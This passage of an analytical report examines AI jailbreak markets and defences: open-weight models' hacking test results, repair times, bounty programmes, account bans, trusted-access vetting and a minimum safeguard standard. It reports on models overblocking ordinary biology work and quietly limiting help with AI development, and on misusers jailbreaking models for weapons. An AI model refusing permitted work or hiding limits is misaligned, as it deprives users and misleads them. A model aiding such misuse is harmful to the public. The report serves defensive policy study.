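Attackers already use substitutes for the most protected models. These include cheap open models and illegally resold access, both of which the NCSC linked to the autumn rise in attacks. Open models can also cost less to run. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

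A lag of several months can still make a large difference to what an attacker can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model in these tests, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven.

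The difference was even larger when the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest closed models gained full control over what the program ran in an average of 20 out of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison comes close to directly measuring *U*ₚ − *U*ₛ, which is what an attacker would gain from a perfect jailbreak of a leading model over using Kimi K3. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the scores don't show how the models would do against a well-run company.

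Part of that advantage may not have lasted long. In October, Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers gave it security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Kimi K3 had failed at similar work in July, but the browser and the test were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

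Hardening may also help maintain the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models at hacking. If general ability is easier to copy than advanced hacking skill, then refusing to demonstrate that skill makes it harder for open-weight developers to catch up. Zhipu's failure with Fable fits this, but Zhipu's switch to another company's model shows that one developer can't maintain the gap alone.

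In a few months, defenders can do much more in computer security than in biology. In early November, Martin reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, as the Firefox experiment shows, so the fix protects only people who install it quickly.

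Open-weight models can help with defence too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both may be right, since few hospitals could match Hugging Face's technical staff.

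The closed models have since moved ahead again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contains no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities from about June 2027. AISI has cautioned that its past measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

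## Can defenders shut down packaged jailbreaks?

Exploit kits declined partly because browsers became safer and began updating themselves, while arrests mostly ended individual kits. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it much faster than browser makers could fix browsers. It can also ban customers, check who they are and pay people to report jailbreaks. Researchers have measured the effects of police action against similar services well, but the evidence on fixes is only a few dated examples.

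### One repair for every user

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of one repair, a classifier that the company added before Claude Fable 5 came back online. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and imposed the export controls that took the model offline on 12 June. Anthropic had the classifier ready by 30 June. When the model returned on 1 July, every user got the repair at once, unlike the browser patches that many people never installed.

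The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order. If a new packaged jailbreak appeared every month, *t* in the earlier formula would be about 0.6 with 18-day repairs and about 0.03 with one-day repairs. But few repairs will be made under pressure from a government, and this jailbreak was minor. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Nobody could use Fable 5 during the repair, so the case is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak keeps working in ordinary use.

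The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still doesn't reach dangerous material. It gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but some users triggered them far more often than others.

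Blocking affected biologists most. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A revised filter in August cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. This helped people asking about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

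When browser makers blocked plug-ins, users lost some features, but web developers could rebuild those features in other ways. Blocking questions about viruses in a language model would leave virologists without a similar workaround, because their work requires asking about viruses.

Other users objected because Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but it warned that users might get more false alarms as it adapted its filters to new threats (Fortune, 2026). The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, so the protected model can change after outsiders test it.

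### How long a jailbreak lasts

The best estimate of how long a jailbreak keeps working still comes from the criminal forums, where users complained after late 2024 that most methods lasted a few days or a week. Developers could give much better figures, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that policymakers and the public currently can't see how quickly developers respond. They want an independent body to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

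The answer also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. Exact wording seems to stop working quickly, since developers block widely shared prompts, and Franco's fixed attacks almost never worked on Anthropic's models. The idea behind the wording can keep working much longer. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, the newer model no longer had any of the ten biology jailbreaks that an expert had found in the older one. But in the other four fields, the *AI Security Leaderboard* report found about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, so even a new model had not removed the weakness. The ten-minute jailbreak in the UK AI Security Institute's test also relied on a flaw that was already public.

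A seller can reword a packaged jailbreak after each fix, so the developer has to recognise reworded versions as well as the original.

Some of that work can be automated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected ten months of dated conversations, some containing jailbreaks, and trained a detector on them. People labelled the first month's data. After that, the detector retrained on its own labels and did as well as one trained on correct labels for the whole period. A second system looked for new attacks by separating the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, then testing whether that part could get harmful answers to other requests.

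That second test checks whether a jailbreak works for other people's questions, as a packaged jailbreak must. A system like this should work best against popular jailbreaks, because they leave more examples in a developer's logs than a private jailbreak with a handful of users would.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Outside testers have helped developers fix weaknesses. Davies described finding and reporting attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's filters, then working with both companies to fix the flaws. Bounty programmes are meant to draw the same help from people who have no working arrangement with the developers.

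Rewards for reporting jailbreaks can compete with what some sellers earn, so a skilled finder does not necessarily lose money by reporting a jailbreak instead of selling it. Anthropic paid the four successful participants in its 2025 demonstration an average of $13,750 each. ThreatDown examined a jailbreak service whose claimed message total would have brought in about $1,840 at its pay-as-you-go price. The service may have earned more from subscriptions, and a jailbreak of a stronger model would probably sell for more.

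But many people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

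Google argues that such programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views have some support, since Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report within weeks, but Grok's weaknesses outside biology remained after a new release. Even if a full fix takes years, a developer that ignores reports loses the chance to make a quick partial fix.

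A developer has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it has a fix, because publishing it would help people misuse the model. But Anthropic's bounty agreement forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If not, the fix protects only one company's model, and a packager can keep selling the jailbreak for other models with the same weakness.

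Anthropic's newer programme for computer-crime jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels may tempt people to sell the jailbreaks they find. The company has also promised that a team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock and start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, but it has set no deadline for finishing that work.

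Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually sending all reports to an independent clearinghouse, which would grade them, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited time. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in computer security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same system, but it still depends on developers being willing to respond.

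### Bans and police raids

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the life-science platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developer was working on the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partner services that store no records, and the chikungunya research continued, with Claude helping to edit papers and other material.

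Larger organisations can prepare for bans. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was copying Claude's reasoning through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

Bans have worked better against some smaller operations, such as the 2025 extortion campaign, which Anthropic says it stopped. But a developer can see only its own service, so it can't easily tell whether a banned user has given up or switched to a competitor.

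The best measurements of the effects of takedowns come from research on "booters", websites that knock a target offline for anyone who pays. Like a packaged jailbreak, a booter costs little and lets its customer use somebody else's skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined five years of attack records and found that closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. After the FBI made arrests and closed many sites in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. When a popular hacking forum closed its market for booters, attacks fell for 13 weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from lawsuits such as Microsoft's against Storm-2139.

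A later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) by Vu, Collier and colleagues, found even shorter effects from an international operation that began in December 2022 and seized booter sites in two waves. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically after one day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically after two. The first wave cut attacks by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

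These effects are small over a year. A fall of one third for ten weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks, and a fall of 20% to 40% for six weeks prevents 2% to 5%. Police would have to repeat such operations every couple of months to keep attacks down, and the weak second wave suggests that repeated operations may not work as well.

The sites that returned still had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, so an operator's quick return can make a takedown look less effective than it was. Anthropic doesn't say how many scientists were still using the life-science platform a month after the ban, which would be the useful figure. The platform probably kept more of its customers than the booters did, because its developer could switch to new accounts without the scientists having to do anything, while a booter's customers had to find its new address.

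The forum closure may be the better model for defenders because it affected the whole trade by removing a place where many sellers found customers. In the earlier formula, closing a market reduces *r*, the share of unskilled people a tool reaches, even if every jailbreak still works.

### Checking the user instead of the request

Trusted-access programmes give vetted people a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to selected organisations for defensive computer security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Unlike the skill barrier, which lets through anyone able to get past the safeguards, these programmes admit people who have a legitimate reason for access.

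Anthropic argues that this is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities." A filter checks only the request, and capable misusers present their work as ordinary science, so openly malicious requests often come from amateurs. A developer therefore needs to know who is asking and for which institution, and to keep enough records to investigate later.

In one of Anthropic's cases outside biology, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, probably on behalf of Russian military customers. The work was significant because of who the customer was, but each request looked mundane, so no content filter was likely to stop it.

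Some evidence also suggests that restricted access works. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic detected attempts by several Chinese companies to copy its publicly available models, but none against Mythos 5 or its preview version. The companies had no easy way to buy access to Mythos, and a small group of approved users is easier to watch than the general public. The extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model also failed. However, very few people have had access to Mythos, and a programme that admitted every qualified biologist would give thieves many more accounts to steal.

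Misusers already buy stolen keys, use false identities and share accounts through resellers. A check at registration doesn't stop someone else from using the account afterwards. In June, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody, although the government's order covered only foreign nationals.

Even a perfect identity check would not be enough, because a real scientist at a real institution may still be doing dangerous work. Anthropic considered the bird flu researcher's institutional context credible. It also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic uses the example to show that stated intentions are unreliable, but it also counts against vetting individuals, since many of Biopreparat's scientists could have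 answered every question about their motives honestly and passed. A vetting programme would also have to judge the institution and the project, which is closer to an intelligence agency's work than a software company's.

Legitimate researchers bear much of the burden. In September 2026 the verification programme was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI for the life sciences. A scientist without an invitation had to work with a weaker model or tighter filters. People at small or little-known institutions, and in countries that a developer doesn't serve, will probably find it hardest to prove they are trustworthy. The burden is easier to justify for work on dangerous viruses than for most of biology, so such a programme's fairness depends heavily on how narrowly the developer defines the restricted area.

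### A minimum for every developer

One developer's repairs and identity checks may do little by themselves, because misusers can switch models. A misuser who would accept any of the four models that FAR.AI tested could choose Grok 4.5, where finding a jailbreak cost the least, an average of $58.

If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, that misuser would still pay $58. If SpaceXAI matched the strongest safeguards, the price would rise to $278, the price of jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would pass $14,000 only after Google matched them too. This comparison assumes that the four models are equally useful, which they aren't, and that the misuser has FAR.AI's toolkit. But it explains why improving the weakest safeguards can protect the public more than further improving the strongest.

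FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards aims to raise the minimum effort needed to jailbreak a model. It covers computer attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Developers must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a set of common types reliably gets usable help in those fields. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that more than one already uses. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and detectors that read its internal signals, so that one can catch what another misses.

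A developer that fails the standard has left known weaknesses open, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are among the most powerful. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that testers have found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. A developer could also pass by training its filters on the listed types of attack, without becoming much safer against others. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should make this harder.

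It is unclear how quickly a weaker developer could comply. FAR.AI describes the remedy as ordinary engineering, but also says the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Grok's progress in biology suggests that a company can close the worst gap in one field within a single release if it chooses to. But compliance is voluntary, and skipping safeguards saves a developer money and annoys fewer customers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for the models they buy and use it to decide which models need the most testing.

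*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the think tank GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective, to compare them, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI's standard partly addresses how to compare safeguards. It doesn't address how much stronger they should become, because it sets the same minimum for a moderately dangerous model and an extremely dangerous one.

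### Where the remedies don't reach

None of these measures can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the developer can't repair those copies. The developer also has no account to ban or identity to check. A common standard could influence future releases, but users could remove most of the safeguards it requires. The police can still close a website that rents out such a model, as they closed the booters, but its customers can download the model themselves. Defenders have only until open-weight models catch up. *SoK* (2026) estimates that, in research on software flaws, this takes about 10 to 12 months from the first capable system.

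Some groups also teach jailbreaking without selling anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members to jailbreak models so they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. This training has no website for police to seize or adverts for investigators to find. Patching the model would still affect the group, but only until its instructors learned a new method or switched models.

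Bans also come too late to affect what a misuser has already built. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but by then the group had simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.
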